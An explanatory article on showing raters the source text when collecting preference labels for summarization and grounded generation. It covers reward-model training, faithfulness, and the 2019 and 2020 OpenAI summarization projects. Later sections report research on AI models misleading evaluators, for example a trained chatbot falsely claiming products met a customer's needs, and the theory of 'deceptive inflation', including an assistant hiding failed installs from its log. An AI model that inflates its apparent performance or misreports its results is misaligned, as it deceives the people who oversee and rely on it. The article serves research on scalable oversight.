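# Showing raters the source document when collecting preference labels for grounded generation

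## What it means to show raters the source

In grounded generation, a language model writes text that must be based on another text, called the source. The model might summarize an article or answer a question from passages that a search engine retrieved, and the reader expects the source to support every statement in the output. Developers train models for this work partly on human judgement. They show a person, called a rater (papers also use labeler, annotator or evaluator), two outputs for the same source and ask which is better. The recorded choice is called a preference label.

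Developers who set up the labelling task decide whether raters can read the source while choosing between outputs. Some interfaces put the whole source next to the outputs, while others put it behind a link or leave it out. The choice matters because an output can read well and still be wrong about its source, and a rater who sees only the output has little evidence for judging its accuracy.

Take an invented case. Someone posts this on an advice forum:

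> My landlord wants to keep $300 of my $900 deposit because of a stain on the bedroom carpet. The stain was there when I moved in last March, and I have photos from that week. He wants an answer by Friday. Should I send him the photos, or go straight to small claims court?

A model produces two summaries.

> Summary A: Landlord wants to keep $300 of deposit for carpet stain. Was there when I moved in, have photos. Send them or small claims?

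> Summary B: My landlord wants to keep my $900 deposit over a carpet stain that was already there when I moved in. I have photos to prove it. Should I send them to him, or take him straight to small claims court?

Everything in Summary A comes from the post, though it is clumsily written. Summary B is better written, but it wrongly states that the landlord wants the whole deposit rather than a third of it.

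### From a choice to a training signal

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, an OpenAI project on summaries of Reddit posts, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) described a three-step procedure. First they sampled summaries of each post from sources including the current model, an earlier version of it and the poster's own summary, and sent pairs to raters, who picked the better one. Then they trained a reward model to predict those picks. A reward model is a second language model whose final layer outputs a single number, the summary's score. Finally they trained the summarizing model by reinforcement learning, which means adjusting it so that its summaries get higher scores. In this last step the reward model replaces the raters, scoring a great many new summaries that no person will read.

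The second step turns choices into scores through this loss, a quantity that training tries to make small:

$$\text{loss}(r_\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_0,\,y_1,\,i)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_i) - r_\theta(x, y_{1-i})\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is the source, and $y_0$ and $y_1$ are the two summaries. The rater preferred $y_i$ and rejected $y_{1-i}$, where $i$ is 0 or 1. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over $D$, the full set of human judgements. The reward model's score for summary $y$ of source $x$ is $r_\theta(x, y)$, where $\theta$ denotes the model's adjustable parameters. The preferred summary's score minus the rejected one's is the model's estimate of the log odds that the rater prefers $y_i$. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts these log odds into a probability, and the negative logarithm makes the loss large when the model gave the rater's choice a low probability.

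Suppose the reward model gives Summary A a score of 1.2 and Summary B a score of 0.2. The difference is 1, so the model's predicted probability that the rater picks A is $\sigma(1)$, or about 0.73. If the rater picked A, the loss on this pair is about 0.31. If the rater picked B, which had a predicted probability of only 0.27, the loss is about 1.31, and training will push B's score up and A's down. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 5 to both changes nothing. This is why Stiennon and colleagues set the zero point afterwards, by shifting the scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero.

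The reward model always receives the post $x$ along with the summary, even if the rater never saw the post. Each entry in $D$ holds a post, two summaries and the number of the winner, but doesn't record what the rater saw. A team could hide every post from its raters and still run the same training code. Suppose a rater without the post picks Summary B for its prose. That label trains the reward model to give the higher score to the summary with the wrong sum, even though the input includes the words "$300 of my $900 deposit". The input contains the information needed to spot the mismatch, but this label doesn't train the model to use it.

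In the third step the summarizing model trains against a reward built from that score:

$$R(x, y) = r_\theta(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi^{\text{RL}}_\phi(y \mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

$\pi^{\text{RL}}_\phi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with parameters $\phi$, assigns to summary $y$ for post $x$. $\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability under the model it started from, which was trained only to imitate human-written summaries. The logarithm grows when the model favours summaries that the starting model would seldom have produced, and $\beta$ sets how heavily this is penalised. The penalty keeps the summaries varied and close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. It does not compare the summary with the post, so apart from what carries over from the starting model, any pressure to get the post right has to come through $r_\theta$,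 and therefore from what the raters noticed.

### Faithfulness, factuality and fluency

Fluency is how well an output reads by itself. *SummEval* (2020), a collection of human ratings of news summaries, defines it more narrowly as the quality of individual sentences, which should have no formatting problems, capitalization errors, or obviously ungrammatical fragments. Researchers still use that wording, for instance in the rating instructions in *Towards a Reliable and Practical Eval Pipeline* (2026). Stiennon and colleagues asked raters to score coherence, which was high if a summary was easy to understand on its own and free of English errors, with understanding counting for more than grammar. A rater can apply any of these standards without a source, and Summary B is better by all of them.

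An output is faithful if it states only what the source supports. *SummEval* calls this consistency. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) tests for it by putting "according to the source" in front of a statement and checking whether the resulting sentence is true. "According to the post, the landlord wants to keep the $900 deposit" fails this test. Raters in that study judged the output as a whole, so a single unsupported detail failed it. Stiennon and colleagues used a seven-point accuracy scale, on which even a small unsupported statement capped the score at 5 and a substantial one brought it down to 4. Summary B would fail the attribution test and probably score 4 on the accuracy scale.

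Factuality means the output is true in the world, whether or not the source supports it. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, distinguish it from faithfulness. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, make the same distinction, following Maynez and colleagues, but note that some researchers treat the source itself as the fact, which makes the two words mean the same thing.

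The landlord example shows why it helps to distinguish faithfulness from factuality. If the poster misremembers and the photos date from May, a summary that mentions photos from the week of the move is faithful to the post but false. If a summary adds that a landlord may not charge a tenant for damage older than the tenancy, the addition is true in many places but unfaithful, because it isn't in the post. A rater can check faithfulness against the post, but to judge factuality the rater has to know the facts already or look them up.

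Maynez and colleagues divide unfaithful statements into intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations. An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents material from the source, as Summary B does with the $900. An extrinsic one adds material that the source does not contain, such as a roommate who witnessed the stain.

The line between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations varies from paper to paper. Suppose a summary says that the poster has until Friday to go to court. Friday and the court both appear in the post, but Friday is the landlord's deadline for a reply. This is intrinsic by Maynez and colleagues' definition, because the summary combines details from the post incorrectly. Ji and colleagues reserve "intrinsic" for output that contradicts the source. Nothing in the post rules out a court deadline on Friday, so the claim looks extrinsic by their definition.

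A rater can stop reading after finding one sentence in the source that contradicts a statement, but has to read the whole source to establish that a statement is an addition. This difference hardly matters when the source is a post of about fifty words, but it does when the source is a book.

Researchers also disagree about whether additions are errors. Maynez and colleagues accept them if they are true and make for a better summary, but concede that the field has no consensus. Ji and colleagues report that most of the literature is warier, because a reader cannot verify the added material from the source. They also report that tolerance for additions is very low in summaries and higher in open-ended conversation, where the system also has to be engaging. A team collecting preference labels has to state in its instructions whether additions count as errors, or each rater will decide individually.

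### What the rater can see

When the source is hidden, the rater sees only the outputs and perhaps the question that prompted them. *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022), a study of how to evaluate summaries, includes such a protocol, in which raters imagine that each text summarizes a longer news article and answer the question "how good do you think this summary is?" For the landlord post, a rater without the source can judge the prose and whether the story is coherent. The rater can also see that the two summaries disagree about the sum, but not which one is right. If Summary A had left the sum out, the rater would see no disagreement, and B would look better informed. Hiding the source does less harm when raters can rely on their own knowledge. Many people would recognize a wrong capital city, for example, but only the poster and the landlord know what the landlord asked for.

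Raters can also be given a link to the source instead of its text. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a public website where a visitor types a question and gets answers from two anonymous models side by side. The answers have clickable citations and an expandable list of references. The visitor can vote at any time, without opening any links, for either answer, for a tie or for "both are bad". If the two summaries of the landlord post each came with a link to it, a rater could check everything in them. A rater who voted without clicking would know no more about the post than one from whom it was hidden, but their vote would count the same as that of a rater who had read it.

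Showing the source in full removes the need to click. *SummEval* showed raters the news article together with its summaries, five at a time. Of the simple arrangements, only this one ensures that a rater can check for both contradictions and additions. The rater can also see what an output leaves out, such as the Friday deadline missing from both summaries of the landlord post. However, a rater who skims the post for Summary B's $900 will find it right beside the word "deposit" and move on without noticing the error.

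The instructions for using the source also matter. When raters in *Revisiting the Gold Standard* did have the article, they rated how well the summary captured its key points and whether it contained "all and only" the important aspects. These questions are mainly about coverage, so a conscientious rater could answer them for the landlord post without comparing the two sums.

When a source is long, raters can be shown an excerpt instead. Rashkin and colleagues allow the source to be a passage from a document, and in one of their conversational tasks it was a single sentence retrieved from Wikipedia. The choice of excerpt affects which errors raters catch. A rater who sees only the first sentence of the landlord post will spot the error in Summary B sooner than one who reads the whole post. If the excerpt is only the second sentence, about the stain and the photos, the rater can confirm most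 of B but cannot catch the wrong sum. That rater may also mark the $300 in Summary A as unsupported, although the post supports it. Excerpts are prone to this kind of over-flagging because a detail missing from the excerpt may still appear elsewhere in the source. Who picks the excerpt also matters, since in some systems the model being judged picks its own.

In a staged reveal, raters see the output first and the source afterwards. Stiennon and colleagues had raters write down a "naive interpretation" of each summary before they saw the post. Rashkin and colleagues first asked raters whether they could interpret all the information in the output. If they answered yes, and only then, they saw the source and were asked whether it supported all of that information.

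Both designs assume that people who have seen the source fill the gaps in a sloppy output without noticing. Summary A ends with "Send them or small claims?" A rater who has just read the post knows that the photos would go to the landlord. Someone who has read only the summary might wonder whether they are meant for a lawyer, and summaries are for people who have not read the original. Staged reveal lets the rater catch that weakness in A before seeing the post, then catch the wrong sum in B as easily as a rater who had the full post from the start, but it requires an extra judgement on every item.

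Showing raters the source lets them check the $900 figure, but it doesn't ensure that they will. Only experiments can show how often raters who can read the source catch fluent but unfaithful outputs. Experiments also need to measure how much time and fatigue the reading adds, and how many fewer labels a team on a fixed budget can collect as a result.

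## What theory predicts when raters cannot see the source

Suppose two summaries are identical except for the sum a landlord wants to keep, which is $300 in one and $900 in the other. In one source post the landlord wants $300, and in another he wants $900. A rater who sees only the summaries compares the same two texts for both posts, so they have no basis for choosing differently. If they pick the $900 summary 60% of the time, they are right 60% of the time on the $900 post and 40% of the time on the $300 post. Over equal numbers of the two posts, half of their labels are right.

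Hiring more raters doesn't fix this, because averaging their labels reduces random noise but doesn't supply the fact they all lack. Outside knowledge helps a little. A rater who knows that landlords usually try to keep the whole deposit can guess $900 and beat chance, but will be wrong about every landlord who wants less. Such labels train a model to write what usually happens, even when the post describes something else.

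The two outputs in this example are equally well written. When the unfaithful output is better written, raters have a reason to prefer it, and they choose the faithful one less than half the time.

### Feedback from a partial view

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what such labels do to training. One of their motivating cases is close to grounded generation: ChatGPT reads web pages that the user never sees, and the user still clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In their setting the model sees the full state of affairs, $s$, while the rater sees only an observation, $o$. The rater forms a belief $B(s \mid o)$ about what the full state might be, and prefers $o$ to $o'$ with probability

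$$P(o \succ o') = \sigma\Big(k\,\big(\mathbb{E}_{B}[G \mid o] - \mathbb{E}_{B}[G \mid o']\big)\Big)$$

$G$ is the true value of a state, $\mathbb{E}_B[G \mid o]$ is the value the rater expects after seeing $o$, and $k$ sets how consistently the rater picks the option with the higher expected value. For a summary, $s$ is the post and the summary together, $o$ is the summary alone, and $G$ is how good the summary is once the post is taken into account. (The paper treats sequences of states, but a single one is enough here.)

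Lang and colleagues assume that raters compute expected values. They concede that real people don't, call the assumption optimistic, and expect practical problems to be at least as bad as those they derive. They also assume unlimited labels and a training procedure that treats the raters as if they had seen everything. A policy $\pi$, meaning the model's way of choosing outputs, has a true average output value $J(\pi)$ and an average value $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$ that raters expect from what they see. Under these assumptions, training maximizes $J_{\text{obs}}$, so it produces the policy that looks best to the raters.

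The gap between the two comes from two kinds of error. With $G_{\text{obs}}(s)$ as the value the rater expects when the state is really $s$, the overestimation and underestimation errors are

$$E^{+}(s) = \max\big(0,\; G_{\text{obs}}(s) - G(s)\big), \qquad E^{-}(s) = \max\big(0,\; G(s) - G_{\text{obs}}(s)\big)$$

A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if it looks better to raters than the truly best policy and they overestimate it more on average. The term does not imply intent. A policy shows *overjustification* if raters underestimate it less than the best policy but it is actually worse, because it gives up too much quality to make its merits visible.

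Lang and colleagues prove that if the policy that looks best is not truly best, and the truly best one doesn't look best, the trained policy must show at least one of these failures. (Their proof needs the state to fix what the rater sees, which holds for a summary with its post removed.) The reason fits in a line. One of the two errors is always zero, so averaging over a policy's outputs gives

$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi) = \bar{E}^{+}(\pi) - \bar{E}^{-}(\pi)$$

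The policy that looks best to raters has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$ than the truly best policy, so $J_{\text{obs}} - J$ is larger for it. Raters must therefore overestimate its outputs more, or underestimate them less, than those of the truly best policy. The result also applies to direct preference optimization, which trains on preference labels without a separate reward model. It does not estimate how large or common the failures are.

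Their software example shows when a rater prefers inflation to honesty. An assistant installs graphics drivers, worth 1 point, and may then try to install a second package, worth 10 points if it succeeds and −5 if it fails. The rater reads only the log. The assistant can suppress error messages, but hiding a failure lowers the total by a further $r$ points. An openly failed attempt therefore totals −4. If the log mentions only the drivers, the rater thinks that the assistant either skipped the package, for a total of 1, or failed and hid it, for a total of $-4-r$. If the rater assigns probability $p$ to a hidden failure, the expected total is $1 - p(5+r)$. Hiding a failure therefore looks better to the rater than admitting it whenever $p < 5/(5+r)$, which is one half when $r = 5$.

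Making raters more suspicious doesn't necessarily fix this. Suppose the second install is so likely to fail that the assistant should stop after the drivers. A suspicious rater sees the same short log, suspects a hidden failure and marks the assistant down, even though it was right to stop. Training then favours attempting the install with full logging, a behaviour called overjustification.

In summarization, inflation would mean stating a sum or a motive more definitely than the post allows, because a rater without the post takes a precise claim as a sign of careful reading. It would also mean leaving out whatever the model failed to work out, since the rater can't tell an omitted deadline from a post that had none. Overjustification would mean padding a good short summary with long quotations or "as the poster explains" to reassure a wary rater, even though this makes the summary worse.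 The theory doesn't fit summarization exactly, because Lang and colleagues set aside systems that report on their own results, and a summary is such a report. The summarizing model writes all the evidence the rater sees, whereas a log comes from the installer, so inflation should be easier in summarization.

A team could keep the post hidden and try to correct for the raters' ignorance afterwards. Lang and colleagues tested this with simulated raters whose beliefs they knew exactly. In four small test cases, ordinary training never found the best policy, while training that took the beliefs into account found it in three, one of them by luck. The correction can still fail because the labels may not contain enough information. Suppose raters think a summary is equally likely to be faithful or unfaithful. They will expect 5 points from it whether they value faithful summaries at 10 and unfaithful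 ones at 0, or value both at 5. Their labels are the same either way, so no analysis of the labels can recover how much they care about faithfulness.

A rater who knew exactly how often the model gets sums wrong could judge its average quality without reading any posts, but Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic. Raters' beliefs about a model are also easy to change. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports a human study in which priming people's beliefs about an agent's capabilities changed which behaviour they preferred. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) makes the correction less demanding by modelling beliefs about a few features of the output rather than whole states of the world. This proposal remains theoretical, and Li, Liu and colleagues object in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side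 Partially Observable Games* (2026) that beliefs specified by hand do not carry over to free-form language.

The closest experimental match to the theory is a simulated shop in *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave a chatbot a table of product facts that the customer could not see, then trained it on the preferences of a simulated customer, played by another language model. Satisfaction rose during training while the true value of the purchases fell below zero. In one exchange, the trained chatbot claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution the customer required, when neither did. The customer could not see the source and gave this unfaithful answer a good rating.

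Liang and colleagues then tested their chatbots with 200 people. Those who used one trained on immediate ratings gave it an average of 3.74 out of 5, but the average fell to 2.65 after buyers learned whether the product met their requirement. A second chatbot, trained on ratings that the simulated customer gave after seeing the outcome, averaged 3.69 before buyers learned the outcome and 3.71 after. People rated the two chatbots almost alike until they could check the answers against the outcome. They weren't shown the product table, so the study doesn't show how well they would have checked it themselves.

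### A model of one comparison

A small model shows how much checking it takes to turn the labels around. The numbers are illustrative. A rater compares a faithful output with an unfaithful one. Let $q$ be the chance that they pick the faithful output on surface alone, and $c$ the chance that checking exposes the other's fault. If the fault comes to light, the faithful output wins. Otherwise the rater falls back on the surface. The faithful output then wins with probability

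$$P = c + (1-c)\,q$$

Set $q = 0.35$, so that the unfaithful output is the more attractive one, as Summary B was. This is a plausible direction: Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, cite earlier studies in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive, flattering or verbose. The labels favour the faithful output once $P$ passes one half, which happens when

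$$c > \frac{0.5 - q}{1 - q} \approx 0.23$$

Raters can miss three in four faults and still produce labels that are right more often than not. If raters cannot see the source and have no outside knowledge, $c = 0$ and $P = 0.35$. At $c = 0.6$, $P = 0.74$.

A reward model that minimizes the pairwise loss over many such pairs learns a score gap of $\ln(P/(1-P))$ in favour of the faithful output. The gap is −0.62 at $c = 0$ and about 1.05 at $c = 0.6$. Training against the score then amplifies the preference in the labels, whichever output it favours. Suppose the starting model writes both outputs equally often and the penalty weight $\beta$ is 0.5. Full optimization would then make the odds of writing the faithful output equal to the square of $P/(1-P)$, so the trained model would write it 22% of the time at $c = 0$ and 89% at $c = 0.6$.

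Raters with a source also make mistakes in the other direction. Let $f$ be the chance that they over-flag the faithful output, and suppose for now that this is independent of $c$. If they flag only one output, the other wins. If they flag both or neither, the surface decides:

$$P = c(1-f) + q\,\big[cf + (1-c)(1-f)\big]$$

With $c = 0.6$ and $f = 0.2$, the first term is 0.48 and the second is 0.35 × 0.44, or about 0.15, so $P$ is about 0.63.

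| Chance of exposing the fault ($c$) | Chance of over-flagging ($f$) | Faithful output wins ($P$) | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.35 | −0.62 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.34 | −0.67 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.74 | 1.05 |

At this rate of over-flagging, the labels favour the faithful output only once $c$ reaches about 0.37. When $c$ is below about 0.12, showing the source makes the labels slightly worse than hiding it, because the raters' false alarms outweigh the few errors they catch.

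### How well the assumptions hold

The assumption that $c$ and $f$ are independent is the easiest to doubt. A rater who flags anything they can't quickly find in the source will have high $c$ and high $f$. For a rater who flags everything, $c = f = 1$ and $P$ falls back to 0.35, as if they had never seen the source. With $q = 0.35$, $P$ cannot exceed 0.425 when $c = f$, so raters have to flag unfaithful outputs clearly more often than faithful ones.

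The model also assumes that an exposed fault always decides the rater's choice. But a rater can notice the wrong sum in Summary B, decide that it's a slip, and still prefer B because it reads better. If only half of the exposed faults change the choice, a $c$ of 0.6 has the same effect as a $c$ of 0.3, and $P$ drops from 0.74 to about 0.55, even without over-flagging. Written instructions could matter as much here as the source does, since they can specify how heavily to count an error.

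Raters can catch some faults from world knowledge alone, which raises $c$ above zero even when the source is hidden and so weakens the case for showing it. If they catch three faults in ten this way, $c$ already exceeds the threshold of 0.23. They are less likely to catch that many when the source is a private post, a new document or fiction. World knowledge can also raise $f$, because a rater may mark a faithful report of something unusual in the source as a mistake.

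The most worrying assumption is that $c$ stays constant. Training a model against the reward score favors faults that raters miss, and if the model learns to produce them, $c$ falls as training goes on. Wen and colleagues tested whether this happens. Their raters had three minutes to read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and a question with two possible answers, and to decide whether the model's answer and supporting argument were right. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong answers that raters approved rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. If the first result is read loosely as a fall in $c$ from 0.59 to 0.35, $P$ would fall from 0.73 to 0.58, although these raters judged single answers, not pairs.

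This evidence has a serious problem. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, reports from a review of the code that the reward models never received the story the questions were about. They could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the story. The model being trained received stories cut so short that 86–88% of examples lacked the information needed to answer, as estimated by another language model. The information argument applies to these reward models just as it does to raters who can't see the source.

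Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full story and switched to a newer language model that could fit it. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% over training. When they withheld the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance. They reran only one of the settings and did not repeat the human study. The original researchers defend the missing text as part of a realistic design, and Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead. But the large fall in detection came from training in which the reward model had no source, so it is weak evidence about what happens when both the raters and the reward model have one.

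The formula for $P$ has no term for the interface, so showing raters the source improves the labels only as far as it raises $c$, and over-flagging reduces that gain. Lang and Forré distinguish between an evaluator who lacks access to the full behaviour and one who has access but lacks the capacity to judge it, such as someone reading a complete proof that they aren't competent to check. Showing the source removes only the lack of access. A rater given three minutes with a long story has access to every line, but their $c$ may still be close to that of a rater who was given only the answer.

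## Early summarization training with raters who read the post

A Reddit post or the opening of a news article takes a minute or two to read, so a team training a model to summarize such texts can give raters the source and enough time to use it. Two OpenAI projects did this, in 2019 and 2020. The 2019 model learned to copy sentences from the source, while the 2020 model mostly wrote its own, and raters usually preferred its summaries to human-written ones. Every rater in both projects could read the source, so neither project tested the effect of showing it, but both are useful as case reports on what raters do with a source they can read.

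Most earlier teams that trained summarizers by reinforcement learning rewarded the model with ROUGE, a score that counts how many word sequences a summary shares with a human-written reference summary. *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (Böhm, Gao and colleagues, 2019) showed that ROUGE is a poor measure of the quality of individual summaries. The paper compared ROUGE and similar measures with crowd workers' ratings of 2,500 summaries of 500 news articles for fluency, redundancy and overall quality. The measures correlated with overall quality at only about 0.26 to 0.33, and more than half of the summaries that scored well on them were not good by the human ratings.

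Böhm and colleagues instead trained a reward model on the ratings, with the article and the summary as input. People rated summarizers trained on this reward higher than those trained on ROUGE. But the rating form had no separate question about faithfulness, so the reward model could learn about it only to the extent that it affected raters' overall quality scores.

### A model that learned to copy

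Working at the same time, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) started from GPT-2, a general language model with 774 million parameters, in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They trained one version on Reddit posts and another on news articles, each with up to 60,000 labels. They cut every text to 500 tokens (roughly 400 words), ending at a line break so that raters would see whole sentences.

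Raters read the text and chose the best of four summaries, which spread the cost of reading over four outputs. The reward model learned to predict the choice $b$ with a four-way version of the pairwise formula:

$$P(b) = \frac{e^{r(x,\,y_b)}}{\sum_{i=0}^{3} e^{r(x,\,y_i)}}$$

The instructions, a few lines long, described a good summary as one that was useful, stated the important points accurately and made sense on its own. A bad summary included information that didn't appear in the text, so even a true addition counted as an error. For news, raters also had to mark a summary down for any quotation that did not appear word for word in the article.

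Raters labelled the model's latest summaries throughout training, and the team retrained the reward model 19 times. The team also tried collecting all 60,000 labels in advance, using only summaries from the starting model. The Reddit model trained on those labels often wrote inaccurate summaries, even though its raters could also read the posts.

Ziegler and colleagues found that their main models were "smart copiers", which copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% on news. To measure faithfulness, the researchers checked 30 summaries per model and source type themselves, counting a summary as accurate if the source supported everything in it. They also had raters compare the copying model with several alternatives on 1,024 texts of each type, with three raters voting on each.

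| Alternative | Accurate, Reddit | Accurate, news | Raters preferred the copying model, Reddit | Raters preferred the copying model, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 6/30 | 6/30 | 96% | 91% |
| Model trained on human-written summaries | 8/30 | 19/30 | 97% | 80% |
| The same, then trained on preference labels | 11/30 | 20/30 | 80% | 74% |
| First three sentences of the source | not checked | not checked | 45% | 40% |
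| Human reference summaries | not checked | not checked | 96% | 84% |

The copying model was accurate 26 times out of 30 on Reddit and 29 out of 30 on news. Samples of 30 give only rough rates, but the gap on Reddit between this model and the one trained on human-written summaries is too large to be chance. Their 95% intervals there are about 70–95% and 14–44%, respectively. The model trained on human-written summaries often swapped names or joined sentences incorrectly.

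So raters who could read the source did reward faithfulness. Ziegler and colleagues offer two explanations for why the model became faithful by copying. One is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. The starting model sometimes copied, and its summaries were accurate when it did. Raters had instructions to penalize inaccuracy but none to penalize copying, so training reinforced copying.

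This doesn't explain why raters preferred copied sentences so strongly to summaries written by people. The other explanation is that some raters checked for copying rather than accuracy because it is much quicker. A rater can find a copied sentence in the post at a glance, but has to understand both texts to check a paraphrase.

On the landlord post, a rater using this shortcut immediately passes a summary that opens with "My landlord wants to keep $300 of my $900 deposit because of a stain on the bedroom carpet". The rater fails Summary A, "Landlord wants to keep $300 of deposit for carpet stain", because it matches no sentence in the post, and also fails Summary B, which has the wrong sum. In the previous section's model, this rater flags faithful and unfaithful paraphrases equally often ($c = f$), and so chooses between them on surface qualities. Training on these labels teaches the summarization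 model to copy but doesn't help it paraphrase faithfully.

The table contains some evidence for this. Ziegler and colleagues also applied preference training to a model that had first learned from human-written summaries. The model kept paraphrasing, copying whole sentences only 6% of the time on Reddit and 30% on news. Preference training raised its accuracy from 8 to 11 out of 30 on Reddit and from 19 to 20 on news, but differences this small could easily be due to chance. If the raters had been checking paraphrases carefully, accuracy would probably have risen more, though the penalty for departing from the starting model may also have limited the gain.

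On Reddit, the model copied selectively. It opened with the post's first three words 28.3% of the time, but only 0.2% of the time when the post began with a filler such as "hi" or "so". But the starting model also skipped such openings, so this does not show that the reward model had learned to do more than reward copying.

Agreement between raters and researchers was poor. Given four summaries of a Reddit post, two researchers picked the same one 61% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. A researcher and a rater matched only 38% of the time. The paper's main text gives this figure as 46%, but the appendix lists 46% as the agreement between two raters. Ziegler and colleagues partly blame the continuous labelling, because a careless rater's labels might already have gone into the reward model by the time the labelling company identified that rater. They also warn against reading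 much into the 96% and 84%. The people judging the final summaries came from the same pool as those whose labels trained the model, so a high score shows that the model suits these raters, even if their judgments were wrong.

### Closer supervision of the raters

Several of the same researchers ran the 2020 project, and they changed how they worked with raters. Stiennon and colleagues first compared many summaries themselves, then hired a few raters and talked through disagreements before writing instructions for a larger group. New raters went through paid training on a shared set of items. For some items, they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept the raters who were fast enough and agreed with them often enough.

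The team paid raters by the hour. Raters paid per comparison earn less if they read the post carefully, so hourly pay removes one reason to take shortcuts like checking for copied text. Raters still had to meet a minimum speed.

For each item, the rater first wrote the "naive interpretation" of each summary described earlier. Then the post appeared, and the rater compared the summaries on a nine-point scale, from confident that one was better to confident that the other was. Stiennon and colleagues say that, in their experience, writing the interpretations helped bring out ambiguities, but they don't present this as a test result. The step may also help with faithfulness, because a rater who has put Summary B's claim into their own words ("the landlord is keeping the whole $900") is more likely to notice when the post says something else.

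The team collected labels in large batches between training runs, which left time to check them. Each rater received 10–20% of their items from a shared pool, so the team could measure agreement and show raters where they differed. Raters could ask questions in a shared chat room, at office hours and sometimes on video calls. The team kept good raters for the whole project and fired the worst performers.

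The instructions for the comparisons listed six qualities in descending order of weight: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style. They gave no firm rules for trading one quality against another and said raters would learn to do this through practice and feedback.

In a separate exercise, raters scored finished models on the stricter seven-point accuracy scale described earlier. Those scores were not used to train the reward model, which learned from comparisons in which accuracy was the third of six considerations.

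Stiennon and colleagues describe a comparison in which four of seven raters preferred an inaccurate summary to an accurate one. In the original post, a woman planning her wedding writes that she is anxious about shopping for dresses. Her mother left when she was 14, and she fears breaking down in front of her future mother-in-law. The preferred summary says she has doubts about whether to try on dresses and about her bridal party. The researchers call this inaccurate because she never says she doubts whether to try them on. The other summary says she expects to turn into "a blubbering baby" and offend her mother-in-law, which is entirely accurate but misses much of the post. The researchers picked this example from ten disputed comparisons to illustrate the conflict between accuracy and coverage, so it doesn't show how often raters prefer the less accurate summary. It's also unclear whether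 the four raters missed the error or noticed it and judged it minor.

Raters and researchers agreed much better than in the first project. On pairs of summaries from one of the smaller models, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time (plus or minus 2 points), and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time (plus or minus 4). Across all the training comparisons, raters and researchers agreed an estimated 73% of the time. The raw percentages from the two projects aren't comparable, because random choices would agree half the time here and a quarter of the time in the earlier four-way task. But in 2019 raters agreed with researchers far less than researchers agreed with each other, and in 2020 that gap had closed.

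High agreement between raters and researchers shows that the raters had learned the researchers' standard, but it does not measure how many unfaithful statements they caught. If both prefer the first wedding summary because it covers more, they agree on a label that favours an unfaithful output.

Raters preferred summaries from the larger trained model, with 6.7 billion parameters, to the posters' own about 70% of the time, or about 65% after correcting for length. They gave the top score for overall quality to 45% of its summaries, 20% of those from a model of the same size trained only on human-written summaries, and 23% of the posters' own. The trained model did better on coherence, accuracy and coverage. Its lead was largest on coverage, the quality that also tracked the overall score closely across models.

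Stiennon and colleagues measured copying by the share of a summary's word pairs that also occur in the post in the same order. On Reddit, the larger trained model copied slightly less than the model it started from (46.0% compared with 48.9%).

### What the reward model learned

A reward model trained on source-visible labels could still make little use of the source, for instance by learning which summaries sound right. Stiennon and colleagues tested theirs on altered summaries. When they swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the larger reward model scored the original higher 97.2% of the time. When raters made small edits to improve summaries, it scored the edited version higher 82.8% of the time, nearly as often as other raters preferred the edit (84.1%).

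These results are encouraging, but the role swap is an easy test. A summary in which a tenant wants to keep part of the landlord's deposit sounds odd even to someone who has never seen the post. Changing $300 to $900 would be a harder test, because both versions sound normal. A second reward model that never received the posts would have shown how many of these cases require the source.

Some of the edits are harder to judge without the post. One rater corrected "she loved me" to "she liked me", and the reward model's score rose by 0.82. Under the pairwise formula, that increase predicts a 69% chance that a rater prefers the corrected version. But in a story about a friend smashing the poster's phone, an edit changed "I lost a good friend" to "I lost a good phone" and the score fell by 0.64, which predicts a 35% chance that a rater prefers the edited version.

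The larger reward model favoured longer summaries more than people did. When an edit made a summary shorter, the model scored the edited version higher only 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time. This bias matters for faithfulness because the simplest way to correct an unsupported statement is to delete it, which usually shortens the summary.

In another test, the researchers added "What should I do?" to summaries of posts from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice. The 1.3-billion-parameter reward model scored the summary with the invented question higher about two times in three, and the larger model did so about one time in four. About two thirds of the posts in the dataset came from relationship forums, where requests for advice are common, so the smaller model had probably learned that good summaries tend to end with a question.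 The raters had read the posts, and the reward model received the posts as input, yet this is a habit we would expect a model to learn from raters who had not seen the source.

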